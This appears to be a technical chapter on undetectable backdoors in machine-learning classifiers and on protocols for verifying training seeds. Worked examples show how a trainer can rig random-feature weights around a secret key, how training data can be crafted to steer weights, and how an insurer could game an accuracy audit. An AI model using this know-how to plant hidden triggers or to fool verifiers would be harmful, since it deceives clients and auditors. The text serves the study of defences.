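*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015; first version July 2014) measured how much freedom this leaves. In its scenario, a standards author secretly knows how to break a certain fraction of the curves that everyone else considers safe. This author tries seeds until one produces a breakable curve, then presents that seed as the first one that passed the public checks.

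The researchers had no secret attack, so as a harmless stand-in they counted a curve as weak if one of its coefficients, written in hexadecimal, started with BADA55EC. One curve in 2³² meets this condition, and only about one in 2¹⁵ passes the public security checks they also required, so the search had to cover roughly 2⁴⁷ seeds. A cluster of 41 graphics cards found a 256-bit curve that met both requirements within seven hours.

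An obvious response is to take away the free choice of seed and use the digits of π or e instead. Cryptographers call such constants nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, after the magician's phrase. The German consortium Brainpool, for instance, derived its curves from the digits of e. But the designer still chooses the rest of the recipe, and Bernstein and colleagues counted options that they thought the public would accept:

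| Choice | Options they used |
|---|---|
| Constant, such as π, √2 or cos(1), or its reciprocal | about 34 |
| Where its digits start, and whether to round | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter that goes into the hash | 9 |
| Length and byte order of the hash input | 12 |
| How to get the seed for the second coefficient from the first | 8 |

The product is about 880,000 recipes, close to 2²⁰. The string BADA55 has a chance of about 1 in 2¹⁷ of appearing somewhere in the 128-digit coefficient they targeted, so they expected several of these recipes to produce it. After a few hours of computing, they had several to choose from. One of them hashes the digits of cos(1) with a current standard hash function and looks simpler than Brainpool's recipe. They also published a second curve containing the same string, generated from the digits of e, to reassure readers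 that they had not picked the string after seeing the results.

If the designer can also vary the prime and the security requirements, the number of recipes exceeds 2³⁰. Other proposals skip the hash and use the smallest coefficient that meets a list of criteria. Bernstein and colleagues found 294,912 combinations of criteria that a designer could justify. Requiring the fastest secure curve leaves fewer than 960, and they knew of no proposal that leaves exactly one.

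These numbers depend on what the public would accept, which the researchers inferred from constants in existing standards and did not test. They also make no claim about whether anyone has rigged a real curve. But they found signs that few people check whether curves match their stated procedure. The procedure in Brainpool's original standard does not produce Brainpool's own curves below 512 bits, and they found no earlier mention of the discrepancy.

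### The NewHope parameter

The closest parallel to a rigged layer of weights comes from NewHope, a method from 2016 that lets two computers agree on a secret key and is meant to withstand quantum computers. It works with polynomials that have 1,024 coefficients, each a whole number modulo q = 12,289. One polynomial, a, is public. Alice picks two secret polynomials s and e whose coefficients lie between −16 and 16, and publishes

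b = as + e.

Without the noise e, anyone could divide b by a and get s. The noise makes finding s a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

In the design that NewHope set out to improve, all users shared one fixed a. Alkim, Ducas and colleagues (2017), in *Post-quantum key exchange*, a revised version of the NewHope paper, show how whoever chose it could have rigged it. The attacker picks two secret polynomials f and g with fairly small coefficients, each equal to 1 plus a multiple of a prime p, where p is at least 65. The attacker then publishes a = g/f. Here is the attack, with a toy example that uses single numbers in place of polynomials and secrets between −3 and 3:

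| Step | Formula | Toy example (q = 1009, p = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Rig the constant | a = g/f mod q | f = 14, g = 27, so a = 74 |
| Alice publishes b | b = as + e mod q | s = 2, e = −3, so b = 145 |
| Multiply b by f | bf = gs + fe mod q | 12 |
| Reduce modulo p | t = s + e | −1 |
| Solve for s | s = (b − t)/(a − 1) mod q | 146/73 = 2 |

In the third row, gs + fe is small enough that reducing it modulo q does not change it. In the fourth, f and g both leave remainder 1 modulo p, so gs + fe has the same remainder as s + e. This sum lies between −6 and 6 in the toy example and between −32 and 32 in NewHope, so its remainder modulo p determines it. Anyone could find s in the toy example by trying seven values, but such a search is infeasible with 1,024 coefficients.

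Under the decisional NTRU assumption, a standard assumption about lattices, no feasible test can distinguish such a ratio from a uniformly random polynomial. But very few polynomials are such ratios. If each coefficient of f and g could take three values, at most about 2³²⁴⁶ of the roughly 2¹³⁹¹¹ polynomials would be ratios. The distribution of the rigged a, like that of a pseudorandom string, is therefore almost as far from uniform as possible, whereas a rigged Q in Dual EC is exactly uniform.

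The same count shows that an honest hash would practically never produce this trapdoor by accident. Deriving a fixed value of a from the digits of π would therefore have stopped this attack. Alkim and colleagues still preferred to avoid a fixed value, partly because designers can manipulate such derivations, as the BADA55 work had shown. Their other reason was that if everyone used the same a, even an honestly generated one, an attacker who found a better algorithm could spend a year of computing on that single lattice problem and then read everyone's messages.

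In NewHope, Alice instead draws a fresh 256-bit seed for each exchange and sends it along with *b*, and both sides expand the seed into *a* with the hash function SHAKE-128. A server may reuse *a* for a few hours to save time. Alice can safely choose the seed alone because she will know the shared key and so gains nothing from a trapdoor, whereas a trainer who chooses the seed for a client's model could gain a great deal from one.

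Even with an honest seed, the expansion function itself can contain the trapdoor. In a footnote, Alkim and colleagues describe a function that reads the output of a secure pseudorandom generator as two small polynomials, f and g, and outputs g/f. Under the NTRU assumption, this function still meets the formal definition of a pseudorandom generator. But that definition assumes a secret seed, and the seed in NewHope is public, so anyone can compute f and g. Alkim and colleagues therefore chose a standard hash function and based their security argument on an idealized model that treats it as a truly random function. Anyone who expands a public training seed has to choose the expansion function with the same care.

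### Fixing the recipe before the draw

Users can't tell where a random-looking object came from by inspecting it. Publishing its seed helps, but doesn't show which other seeds and recipes the designer rejected. The designer also has to fix the whole procedure before anyone can choose or know its input. In *Trap Me If You Can*, Baignères, Delerablée and colleagues (2015) tried this with a project called the Million Dollar Curve. CryptoExperts explain on the project's website that they first published the complete method and its source code, including the step that extracts the seed, and let future lottery draws determine the seed.

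In a mailing-list post titled *Million Dollar Curve*, Bernstein (2016) objected to using lotteries as the source of randomness, citing an insider who had installed malicious software on the computer that drew the numbers for the US lottery Hot Lotto and had won $14.3 million. Maxwell (2016), replying under the same title, agreed that there were better sources, but his preferred scheme also begins with everyone agreeing on exactly how to use the random value, in a document with a known hash and ideally as a program that produces the entire system from a seed.

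## The 2022 attack: backdoors hidden in random features

A rigged polynomial in NewHope would pass every feasible test of randomness and still let its maker read other people's messages. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a layer of weights can hide a secret in much the same way.

### Honest training

Their main attack targets random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap substitute for methods that classify an input by its similarity to known examples. An input x is a list of d numbers, such as the details of a loan applicant. The network has m features, each of which turns x into a single number. Training has three steps:

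1. For each feature i, draw a row gᵢ of d weights from the standard Gaussian distribution, and draw a phase bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) for every feature and every training example. Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product: multiply the matching entries of gᵢ and x and add up the results.
3. Train one weight wᵢ per feature, using any method for fitting a linear classifier.

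The finished classifier is

h(x) = sgn( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where sgn gives +1 if the sum, or score, is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training sets only the weights wᵢ, and the rows and phases stay frozen.

The cosines measure how similar two inputs are. If two inputs are a distance r apart, their features have a correlation of e^(−2π²r²) over the random draw. This is about 0.82 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.007, or almost no correlation, at a distance of 0.5. For the network to reproduce this measure accurately on all inputs at once, m has to grow slightly faster than d.

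### Drawing the rows around a key

A dishonest trainer first picks a secret list of d numbers, the backdoor key, and then draws each row so that ⟨gᵢ, key⟩ lies very close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. The phases, the data and the training of w stay the same. To flip the classifier's answer on an input x, the key holder submits x + key.

If a feature has ⟨g, x⟩ + b = 0.10, its value is cos(2π × 0.10) = 0.809. If ⟨g, key⟩ is 3.5, adding the key to the input x raises 0.10 to 3.60. The cosine repeats every whole turn, so the three whole turns have no effect, and the remaining half turn changes the sign, giving −0.809.

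The same thing happens to every other feature. Here is a network with three of them:

| Feature | Weight w | ⟨g, x⟩ + b | Cosine for x | ⟨g, key⟩ | Cosine for x + key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.809 | 3.5 | −0.809 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.30 | −0.309 | −1.5 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | −0.951 | 0.5 | 0.951 |

The score for x is −0.264 and the score for x + key is 0.264, so the answer changes from −1 to +1. The trainer can arrange this without knowing the weights w, because adding the key flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the sign of their weighted sum whatever the weights are. The attack therefore works with any method of fitting the linear classifier, including methods that guard against adversarial examples.

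*Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), notes on a lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the inventors of the attack, describes a variant of the backdoor in which each row's inner product with the key is close to a whole number. Adding the key to an input then barely changes any of the cosines. The attacker can make the key as long as they like, so two very different inputs can get the same answer.

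### How large the key is and how exact the rows must be

A backdoor is more useful if its key changes little about the input. In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the trainer picks a whole number c, and the key has only d^(1/c) non-zero entries, in random positions. Its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 2d^(1/2c). For d = 10,000 and c = 4, the key has a length of about 6.3 and changes 10 of the input's 10,000 numbers, each typically by about 2.

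The inner products are only approximately half-integers. If ⟨g, key⟩ is 3.47 instead of 3.5, the feature in the example goes from 0.809 to −0.905. Small errors like this can add up over many features. Let k be the number of non-zero entries in the key, and suppose that every inner product is within k^(−p) of a half-integer, where p is a precision exponent that the trainer chooses. If the weights w have length 1, the score for x + key differs from the exact opposite of the score for x by at most about

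√m × k^(−p),

ignoring a constant factor. The answer is certain to flip if the score for x is farther from zero than that.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the score on every valid input is at least 1/m^a away from zero, for some constant a. The trainer can then choose p large enough to make the error smaller than this margin. Goldwasser and colleagues call the assumption ironic because it excludes the inputs nearest the boundary between the two answers, where a key holder could already find adversarial examples by ordinary methods. If the margin holds for only some inputs, the backdoor still works on those.

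Collins and colleagues found a gap in this step of the proof. The original argument sets the precision exponent above a + 10, but the required value also depends on how fast m grows relative to d. The theorem still holds because the trainer can choose any constant, and a large enough one always exists.

### Why the client cannot see it

An honest row's inner product with the key follows a bell curve. In the example with d = 10,000, its standard deviation is 6.3, so it can land anywhere in a range spanning many integers. The rigged rows' inner products follow roughly the same curve but cluster in narrow bands around the half-integers. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the rows lie in thin parallel slabs.

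Anyone who knows the key can compute the inner products and see the bands. Someone without it has to find the right direction in d-dimensional space. A single weight reveals almost nothing, because it mixes a small contribution from the hidden direction with ordinary noise from the other directions.

The proof that this search is infeasible starts from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Somebody receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a row of k Gaussian numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. Either every z is random, or

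z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + noise, without its whole-number part,

where u is a secret direction of length 1 and γ is at least 2√k. The task is to tell which. For example, if γ is 6 and ⟨y, u⟩ is 0.75, the product is 4.5 and z is close to 0.5. Suppose someone had a fast test that could distinguish backdoored models from honest ones. They could use it to solve this problem:

1. Keep only the pairs in which z is close to 0.5, then discard the z's. If the z's were random, the remaining rows y are ordinary Gaussian rows. Otherwise their inner products with γu are all close to half-integers.
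2. Put the k entries of each row in the same k randomly chosen positions of a longer row with d entries, and fill the other positions with fresh Gaussian numbers.
3. Train a classifier on the client's data, with these as its rows. If the z's were random, the result is an honest model. Otherwise it is a backdoored one with the key γu, padded with zeros.
4. Run the test on the model.

All of these steps are fast, so a fast test for backdoors would give a fast solution to Continuous Learning With Errors. In 2021 Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved that such a solution would give a fast quantum algorithm for two problems about lattices. One is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest non-zero vector, and the other is to find a full set of short vectors that point in independent directions. The algorithm would work on every lattice, though its answers could be too large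 by a polynomial factor. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of the two problems is infeasible for quantum computers. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

According to Collins and colleagues, a later paper by Neekon Vafa, Vaikuntanathan and others gives a simpler argument that doesn't use a quantum algorithm. It starts from ordinary Learning With Errors, the problem of finding a secret from noisy linear equations. NewHope's b = as + e is a polynomial version of this problem.

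The proof covers, among other tests, the spectral methods that researchers use to find other kinds of backdoor. These methods look for directions in which the data vary unusually. A client with unlimited computing power could still find the hidden direction by trying every direction, because a moderate number of rows contains enough information to identify it.

### A second version with ReLU units

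Goldwasser and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a network that uses ReLU units instead of cosines. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In the honest version, the trainer draws Gaussian rows gᵢ and uses the data to set a threshold. The network computes max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) for each row and outputs +1 if the average exceeds the threshold.

To rig it, the trainer picks a secret direction s of length 1 with few non-zero entries, and draws rows whose variance along s is 1 + θ instead of 1. The key holder adds λs to the input, where λ is a number of their choice. Suppose that θ is 1, λ is 2 and the original input has length 1. Before the change, the inner products have a standard deviation of 1 and the units' average output is about 0.40. Afterwards, if x and s are at right angles, the standard deviation is

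√(1 + λ²(1 + θ)) = √(1 + 4 × 2) = 3,

and the average is about 1.20. The proof assumes that the threshold is at most about 1, so the answer becomes +1. This backdoor works in one direction only, which would be enough to get a loan approved.

Finding s from the rows is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the search for a direction with few non-zero entries along which data vary unusually much. If the number of rows is proportional to d and s has no more than about √d non-zero entries, finding s is as hard as the planted clique problem. That problem is to tell whether someone has hidden a group of nodes that are all linked to each other in a large random network. Computer scientists widely believe that it is infeasible to solve if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes.

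In this version, though, the key gives little advantage. In any ReLU network of this kind, with or without a backdoor, a longer input produces a higher average. An outsider can also raise the standard deviation to 3 by adding a vector of length 2.83 in some other direction at right angles to x. In general, the key makes the necessary change smaller by a factor of only √(1 + θ), here 1.41. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimize this version and only sketched the proof. The version mainly shows that the method does not depend on cosines. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2026 result that uses sparse PCA to hide backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers.

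### Building it in Python

The 2022 paper came without code. *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, van Harskamp's thesis from Radboud University, covers both the cosine and the ReLU network. In September 2026, Collins and colleagues from Old Dominion University and an NSA research laboratory published a working version of the cosine backdoor. Their main experiment used 1,200 features, 6,000 training examples, inputs of 64 numbers and a key with 10 non-zero entries.

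The researchers drew the rigged rows in two ways. The simpler was to draw honest rows, add a little noise to their inner products with the key, and keep only those whose result was close to a half-integer. When "close" meant within 0.1, about one row in five was kept. The number of rejected draws increases quickly with the precision, and for larger keys the researchers would have needed tens of millions of draws. The second method avoids rejected draws by picking one of the bands at random, weighted by the bell curve, and then a position within that band. The rest of the row is ordinary Gaussian noise at right angles to the key.

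The backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for an honest one. How well the key worked depended on the precision exponent:

| | Exponent 1 | Exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed distance from a half-integer | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| √m × that distance | 3.46 | 0.035 |
| Answers flipped by the key | 86.9% | 99.8% or 99.9%, depending on the method |
| Answers flipped by a random false key | 48.9% | 48.8% or 50.0% |

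The first attempt fell short because the program picked the smallest exponent that kept nearly all inner products within the allowed distance, without accounting for the classifier's margin. With an exponent of 3, the key flipped at least 99.9% of answers in all ten settings the researchers tried, with 64 to 128 input numbers and keys of 5 to 40 non-zero entries.

The researchers then compared the backdoored model with an honest one in six tests, counting a p-value below 0.05 as a detection. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference.

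| What the test examined | Result at exponent 1 |
|---|---|
| Whether the weights follow the standard bell curve | p = 0.394 |
| Whether the weights follow any bell curve | p = 0.178 |
| Whether the matrix of weights has unusual directions | none found |
| Distribution of the scores | p = 0.081 |
| Share of inputs classified as +1 | p = 0.737 |
| Distribution of the scores after rescaling | p = 0.306 |

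At exponent 3 the model passed all six again, with both ways of drawing the rows.

The researchers worried that their tests might be too weak, so they also compared two honest models with each other and again found no difference. This shows that the tests raise no false alarms, but the researchers would have to run them on a badly hidden backdoor to learn whether they can detect one. They also did not try tests in which each query depends on earlier answers.

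Collins and colleagues do not claim that their models are cryptographically secure. The lattice proof describes what happens as the parameters grow, and they chose their dimensions for convenience. The difficulty of the lattice problem depends on k, the number of non-zero entries in the key, because the proof hides a k-dimensional problem inside the larger rows. With 10 non-zero entries, that problem has only about 10 dimensions, far too few to be hard. For comparison, NewHope's polynomials have 1,024 coefficients. A key with 1,024 non-zero entries requires inputs of about a million numbers if c is 2, and about a trillion if c is 4. Smaller keys may also be hard to find, since a tester does not know which positions the non-zero entries occupy, but the proof does not guarantee this. The 2026 experiments therefore confirm that the backdoor works and is easy to build, but they cannot confirm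 that it is well hidden at the sizes tested.

### One altered input gives the key away

The key holder adds the same key to every input. Anyone who sees an original x and its altered version can recover the key by subtracting x from the altered version. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and call the backdoor "highly replicable".

The backdoor is undetectable only while the key stays secret, and a customer of Snoogle's profile-cleaning service could work out the key by comparing the two versions of their own application. After a single purchase, they could sell the service themselves. They could also take the key to the bank, which could then compute its inner product with each row of the classifier. In a model with 1,200 features and a precision of 0.001, all 1,200 results would lie within 0.001 of a half-integer. In a model without the backdoor, each would do so with a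 probability of about 1 in 500, so chance could not explain the pattern.

The bank might even find the key without an informant. Collins and colleagues point out that repeated use could leave a pattern in stored inputs, because the same difference would keep appearing between otherwise unrelated applications. If rejected customers reapply with altered details, the bank's files contain both versions.

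The backdoor based on digital signatures avoids this problem, since seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, but it has no proof of white-box undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor with both advantages.

### Flipping answers without the key

Bogdanov and colleagues report a more basic objection, that an attacker without the key can do better than the key holder. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, and express it as a backdoor's strength, which is above 1 only if the key lets its holder do something others can't. The random Fourier backdoor has a strength below 1.

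This is consistent with the 2022 paper's figure of about √d for natural adversarial examples, because that figure comes from a theorem about how close adversarial examples must be, which does not exclude closer ones. Choi and Wu explain the theorem for inputs made of n random bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of all inputs, then almost every input is within a small multiple of √n bit flips of one that the classifier gets wrong. For n = 10,000, at least 98.7% of inputs are within 300 flips. Some classifiers can be fooled with far fewer flips than the theorem guarantees.

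In networks with random Fourier features, for example, the key has a length of at least 2, while the honest features of two inputs are almost unrelated when the inputs are only 0.5 apart. Moving an input by the length of the key in nearly any direction therefore scrambles all the features, and the new score is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Consistent with this, the false keys in the 2026 experiments flipped about half of all answers. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor responds only to its own key. However, it also means that an outsider who can query the model needs about two random attempts, on average, to flip an answer. An outsider who has the weights can also search for a smaller change.

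The key still has practical advantages. It works on almost every input at the first attempt, and its user doesn't need the weights or the ability to query the model. Snoogle's customers could alter their applications at home, while an outsider would have to test several versions on the bank's system or obtain a copy of it. But a bank that worries about manipulated applications should not use such a fragile classifier, even if an honest trainer made it.

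### What survives

Neither objection affects the proof that the rigged rows are indistinguishable from honest ones. Leaked keys and fragile classifiers make this backdoor less useful, but they do not help a client find it.

The result also doesn't extend to all models. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Vafa, describes white-box undetectable backdoors as possible for "a limited class of models". Both networks in the 2022 paper rely on a frozen random layer. Goldwasser and colleagues called their construction a proof of concept and left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

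## Taking the seed away from the trainer: three options and what each guarantees

Snoogle can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor by tampering only with its random numbers, so the bank needs some assurance about where those numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues already draw this conclusion in their introduction. Even if the trainer has to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, they argue, the client also needs one of three things:

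- the verifier gives the trainer the random numbers as part of the input;
- the trainer proves that it sampled them correctly;
- several servers, not all of them dishonest, generate them with a coin-flipping protocol.

Their introduction gives each option only a clause. The steps for a training run can be filled in with standard cryptographic tools.

### Three protocols

Every version starts with a commitment to the training data and the code, including the seed expansion and a rule for restarting a run that crashes. The bank supplies both the data and the code, so it doesn't need a commitment from Snoogle. A regulator checking an AI developer does need one from the developer, such as a hash of the data and code.

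If the verifier supplies the random numbers, the rest is short:

1. The verifier tosses 256 coins and sends the trainer the result, the seed s.
2. The trainer expands s into all the random numbers of the run, trains, and returns the weights.
3. The verifier checks that the committed data and code, run with s, give these weights.

The verifier has to trust only its own source of randomness, but anyone else who uses the model has to trust the verifier, because it could have chosen s together with the trainer.

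A trainer who works alone cannot prove that a number is random, because fair coins can produce any string. Somebody else has to contribute. Blum's method for giving Alice a secret random number works here too:

1. Along with the data and code, the trainer commits to a random string r.
2. The verifier replies with a random string t.
3. The trainer trains with the seed s = r ⊕ t.
4. The trainer gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a claim is true but reveals nothing else. The claim is that the weights come from the committed data, the committed code and the seed r ⊕ t.

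The verifier never learns s, which matters when the random numbers have to stay secret. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise during training so the finished model reveals little about any one person's record. A trainer may want to add less noise, because noise makes the model less accurate, and a verifier who knew the noise could subtract it. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that guards against both. The noise still protects the data if the verifier cheats with unlimited computing power, and the larger a trainer's privacy violation, the more likely the trainer is to be caught.

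Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such proofs takes the trainer considerably more work than training alone. For a simple linear classifier on a dataset the size of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the earlier method took about 100 hours. Bell and colleagues needed three hours on a laptop, partly because their training method uses less randomness. With n training examples, it needs about log₂ n noise values per weight, which is 16 for 60,000 examples.

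In the multi-server version, the servers draw s in a coin-flipping protocol after the trainer has committed, or everyone reads it from a randomness beacon in a round they chose beforehand. A beacon can also replace the verifier's coins in a zero-knowledge protocol. Bell and colleagues note that with trusted public randomness, anyone could check the record of their proof, although their implementation does not offer this.

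| Who draws the seed | Whom the verifier has to trust | Whom outsiders have to trust | Who learns the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier | Nobody else | The verifier | Trainer and verifier |
| Trainer and verifier together | Nobody else | At least one of the two | The trainer |
| Several servers | At least one server | At least one server | Everyone |

The servers' version also requires that no server can spoil the result by quitting.

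Some proofs about a secret seed do not belong in the second row. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a public mode, which publishes the seed, and a private mode, in which the data sampler runs on a secret number available only to the proof system. If the trainer alone picks this number, the proof shows that the trainer used it consistently, but not that it was random.

### The guarantee

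All three protocols aim to meet the same conditions:

1. The trainer fixed the data and the code before anyone could predict the seed.
2. The seed is uniformly random, whatever the trainer knew or did beforehand.
3. The weights are the result of running the committed code on the committed data with this seed.

The weights then have exactly the distribution that an honest trainer would get from the same data and code. The first two conditions make the seed independent of the data and code, as in an honest run. The third makes the weights a fixed function of the data, code and seed. An honest trainer applies the same function to a seed with the same distribution, so the total variation distance between the two weight distributions is zero.

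The guarantee is that the trainer's random coins have the right distribution and that the trainer holds no secret about them. The second condition is needed because a rigged point Q in Dual EC has exactly the same distribution as an honest one, but its designer knows the secret multiplier. Here, the trainer could not plan anything around the seed before seeing it. After seeing it, the trainer can only do calculations that anyone else with the same seed, data and code could do. If the trainer's program finds a backdoor key with probability q, an outsider who runs that program also finds one with probability q.

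This second part is the important one for the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues. Their dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in how it generates the first layer, where it plants a secret vector that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. Honest layers of this kind also contain such vectors, but under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient algorithm can find one from the weights. An honest seed leaves these vectors in place but ensures that the trainer has no better chance of knowing one than anybody else.

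Two models trained with the same seed and data order can still end up with different weights if they are trained on different types of graphics processor, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). A trainer who can choose the processor therefore has some choice over the resulting weights, and a verifier who tolerates small differences gives the trainer more.

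The guarantee is also only relative to honest models made from the same data and code. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a more serious limitation than the overhead of the proofs. Their three options suit a client who buys only computing power. If the client also buys expertise, the trainer writes the code, and the client has no honest version of the code to compare it with. They call this case considerably harder and leave it for future work.

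### What each condition prevents

The verifier can check the training run but let the trainer choose the starting weights, as in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020). The trainer records the starting weights and the other details of the run in a tree of hashes and signs it, and the verifier confirms that training from those weights gives the final model. Snoogle could still pass this check by recording starting weights that include a rigged layer and training honestly from there.

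*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) adds a statistical test of whether the starting weights in each layer follow the distribution that the trainer claims. The test does not help against the 2022 backdoor, because the backdoor's rigged rows pass such tests.

A random seed also fails to protect the verifier if the trainer learns it early. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes a blockchain that rewards people for training models and takes the seed for each run from the previous block. Nobody can know the seed before that block exists, so a run prepared in advance uses the wrong random numbers and fails the check. The paper also mentions that if everyone gets the same seed, an attacker could submit another person's trained model as their own. Hashing the trainer's identity into the seed would prevent this.

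If the trainer commits to the data but not to the code, it can cancel the seed's effect after seeing the seed. Suppose the seed expansion gives 0.31 for a weight and a rigged layer needs 0.85. The trainer adds a line to the code that increases this weight by 0.54. Adding one constant for each weight can turn any honest layer into any rigged one. For 1,200 features and inputs of 64 numbers, that takes 76,800 constants. They would look like random noise, and a trainer could pass them off as the result of earlier training.

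Data can do a similar job. Choi and colleagues describe attackers who know the current weights and make up training examples that push them in a chosen direction. Here is a small case. A model has two weights, w, and scores an input x by the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. One training step on an example with the label y changes the weights to

w + 0.5 × (y − ⟨w, x⟩) × x.

The seed gives the starting weights (0.3, −0.8), and the trainer wants to end up with (1.1, −0.4). It invents the example x = (2, 1) with the label y = 0.6. The score is −0.2, so the step adds 0.5 × 0.8 × (2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4), which gives exactly the target weights. If the trainer had to choose this example before it knew the seed, it would probably miss the target. For instance, the same example would move the starting weights (−0.5, 0.4) to (0.7, 1.0).

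Choi and colleagues enforce the right order without a second party by computing the seed from the data:

s = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r ).

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a public hash function, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks to run several experiments on the same data. The verifier can recompute s from the hashes of the examples alone, then check the starting weights and the data order. If the trainer changes a single bit in one example, it gets an unrelated seed, and the examples it invented for the old starting weights no longer work. Choi and colleagues admit that this scheme would not stop examples that push the weights in a chosen direction from nearly any starting point, but they know of no way to make such examples.

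The order matters for test data too. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) imagine an insurance company that wants to deny most claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. The company sees the audit cases in advance and includes them in its training data with the correct answers, along with slightly altered copies of each case labeled "deny". It then trains a model honestly on this data and proves that it did so. In one of their experiments, a model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but was right on only about 30% of new cases from the same source.

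A fair seed would not have helped, because the fault is in the data. Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published auditing schemes were at least partly vulnerable to this type of attack. They propose using test data that is independent of the model and its training data. An auditor can get such data by drawing fresh cases after the trainer has committed to both.

Finally, if the verifier supplies a perfectly random seed but never checks the run, the trainer can ignore the seed, or use it and then add the module that checks inputs for a digital signature. If the first layer is frozen, the verifier can easily check that layer by expanding the seed and comparing the result with the first layer of the finished model. This rules out the 2022 cosine backdoor, which needs rigged rows, but doesn't cover the trained weights or any extra modules.

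### A verifier who supplies the weights

If the verifier can choose the random numbers freely, it can plant the backdoor itself. Suppose the bank hires an audit firm, which sends Snoogle a complete first layer for the loan classifier. The firm has drawn the rows using its own secret key. Snoogle follows the firm's instructions, trains honestly and proves every step. The bank receives a classifier with valid proofs of training, but the audit firm can now sell the profile-cleaning service. Snoogle can't detect the backdoor, because the proof that such backdoors are undetectable applies whether the trainer or the auditor plants them.

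A simple change prevents this. The auditor supplies a short seed in place of the weights, and a fixed public hash function does the rest. For each weight, the trainer hashes the seed together with the row and column number and reads the output as two numbers u and v between 0 and 1. A standard formula turns them into a Gaussian value:

√(−2 ln u) × cos(2πv).

If u is 0.5 and v is 0.1, the weight is 0.953. An auditor who wants a particular weight can look for a seed that produces it, but the same seed also determines all the other weights.

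How likely is it that some seed happens to produce a backdoored layer? A rough calculation, which does not come from the papers on the attack, uses the sizes from the experiment by Collins and colleagues. Their main network had 1,200 features, and at the looser tolerance of 0.1, an honest row fits a given key with a probability of about 0.2. All 1,200 rows fit with a probability of about

0.2¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁸³⁹.

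There are about 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit seeds. If the hash function behaves like a random function, the probability that any of them produces a layer that fits this key is about 10⁻⁷⁶². Even an auditor with unlimited time who tried every seed would almost certainly find none that worked. A key that fits only 90% of the rows might still be of some use, but the probability that a given seed produces such a fit is below 10⁻⁵⁹⁰.

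The auditor could also pick the seed first and then look for a matching key. With 64 entries of 32 bits each, there are about 10⁶¹⁷ possible keys. Multiplying by the number of seeds gives about 10⁶⁹⁴ combinations, and the chance that any of them fits on all 1,200 rows is still about 10⁻¹⁴⁵.

These numbers apply to the cosine backdoor, but not to the layers that Bogdanov and colleagues study, where harmful vectors do exist.

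### Why an ordinary pseudorandom generator is not enough

The calculation treats the hash as a random function because the usual definition of a pseudorandom generator doesn't cover a seed picked by the trainer. That definition assumes that somebody draws the seed uniformly and keeps it secret, but the trainer's seed need not be uniform.

For example, take a good generator G and change it in one place. If the first 128 bits of the seed are all zero, the new generator outputs a layer that its designer has rigged in advance. Otherwise it outputs the same thing as G. A uniformly random seed triggers the exception with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸, which is too rare for any feasible test to detect, so the new generator still satisfies the definition. But a trainer who knows about the exception and picks the seed can choose one that starts with 128 zeros.

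If an honest verifier draws the seed, this generator is harmless. The function in NewHope's footnote is worse, because anyone who learns the seed also gets the trapdoor, even if the seed was drawn fairly. A training seed is usually public or at least known to the trainer, so the seed expansion needs a stronger property than pseudorandomness. It must be infeasible to find any seed together with a secret that works for that seed's output.

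Choi and colleagues get this property by treating the hash as a truly random function, as the designers of NewHope did. Under this assumption, a trainer looking for a useful seed can do no better than guess and check. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that no real function is truly random, and leave finding a better-suited tool to future work. In practice, the committed code should name a standard hash function.

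### Trying again

Guessing and checking can still be worthwhile. Suppose a trainer can try k seeds and keep the result it likes best. Let p be the probability that one honest seed produces a certain outcome, such as a model that approves a certain application. The trainer can get this outcome only if at least one of the k seeds produces it. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the trainer succeeds with a probability of at most

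p + p + … + p = kp.

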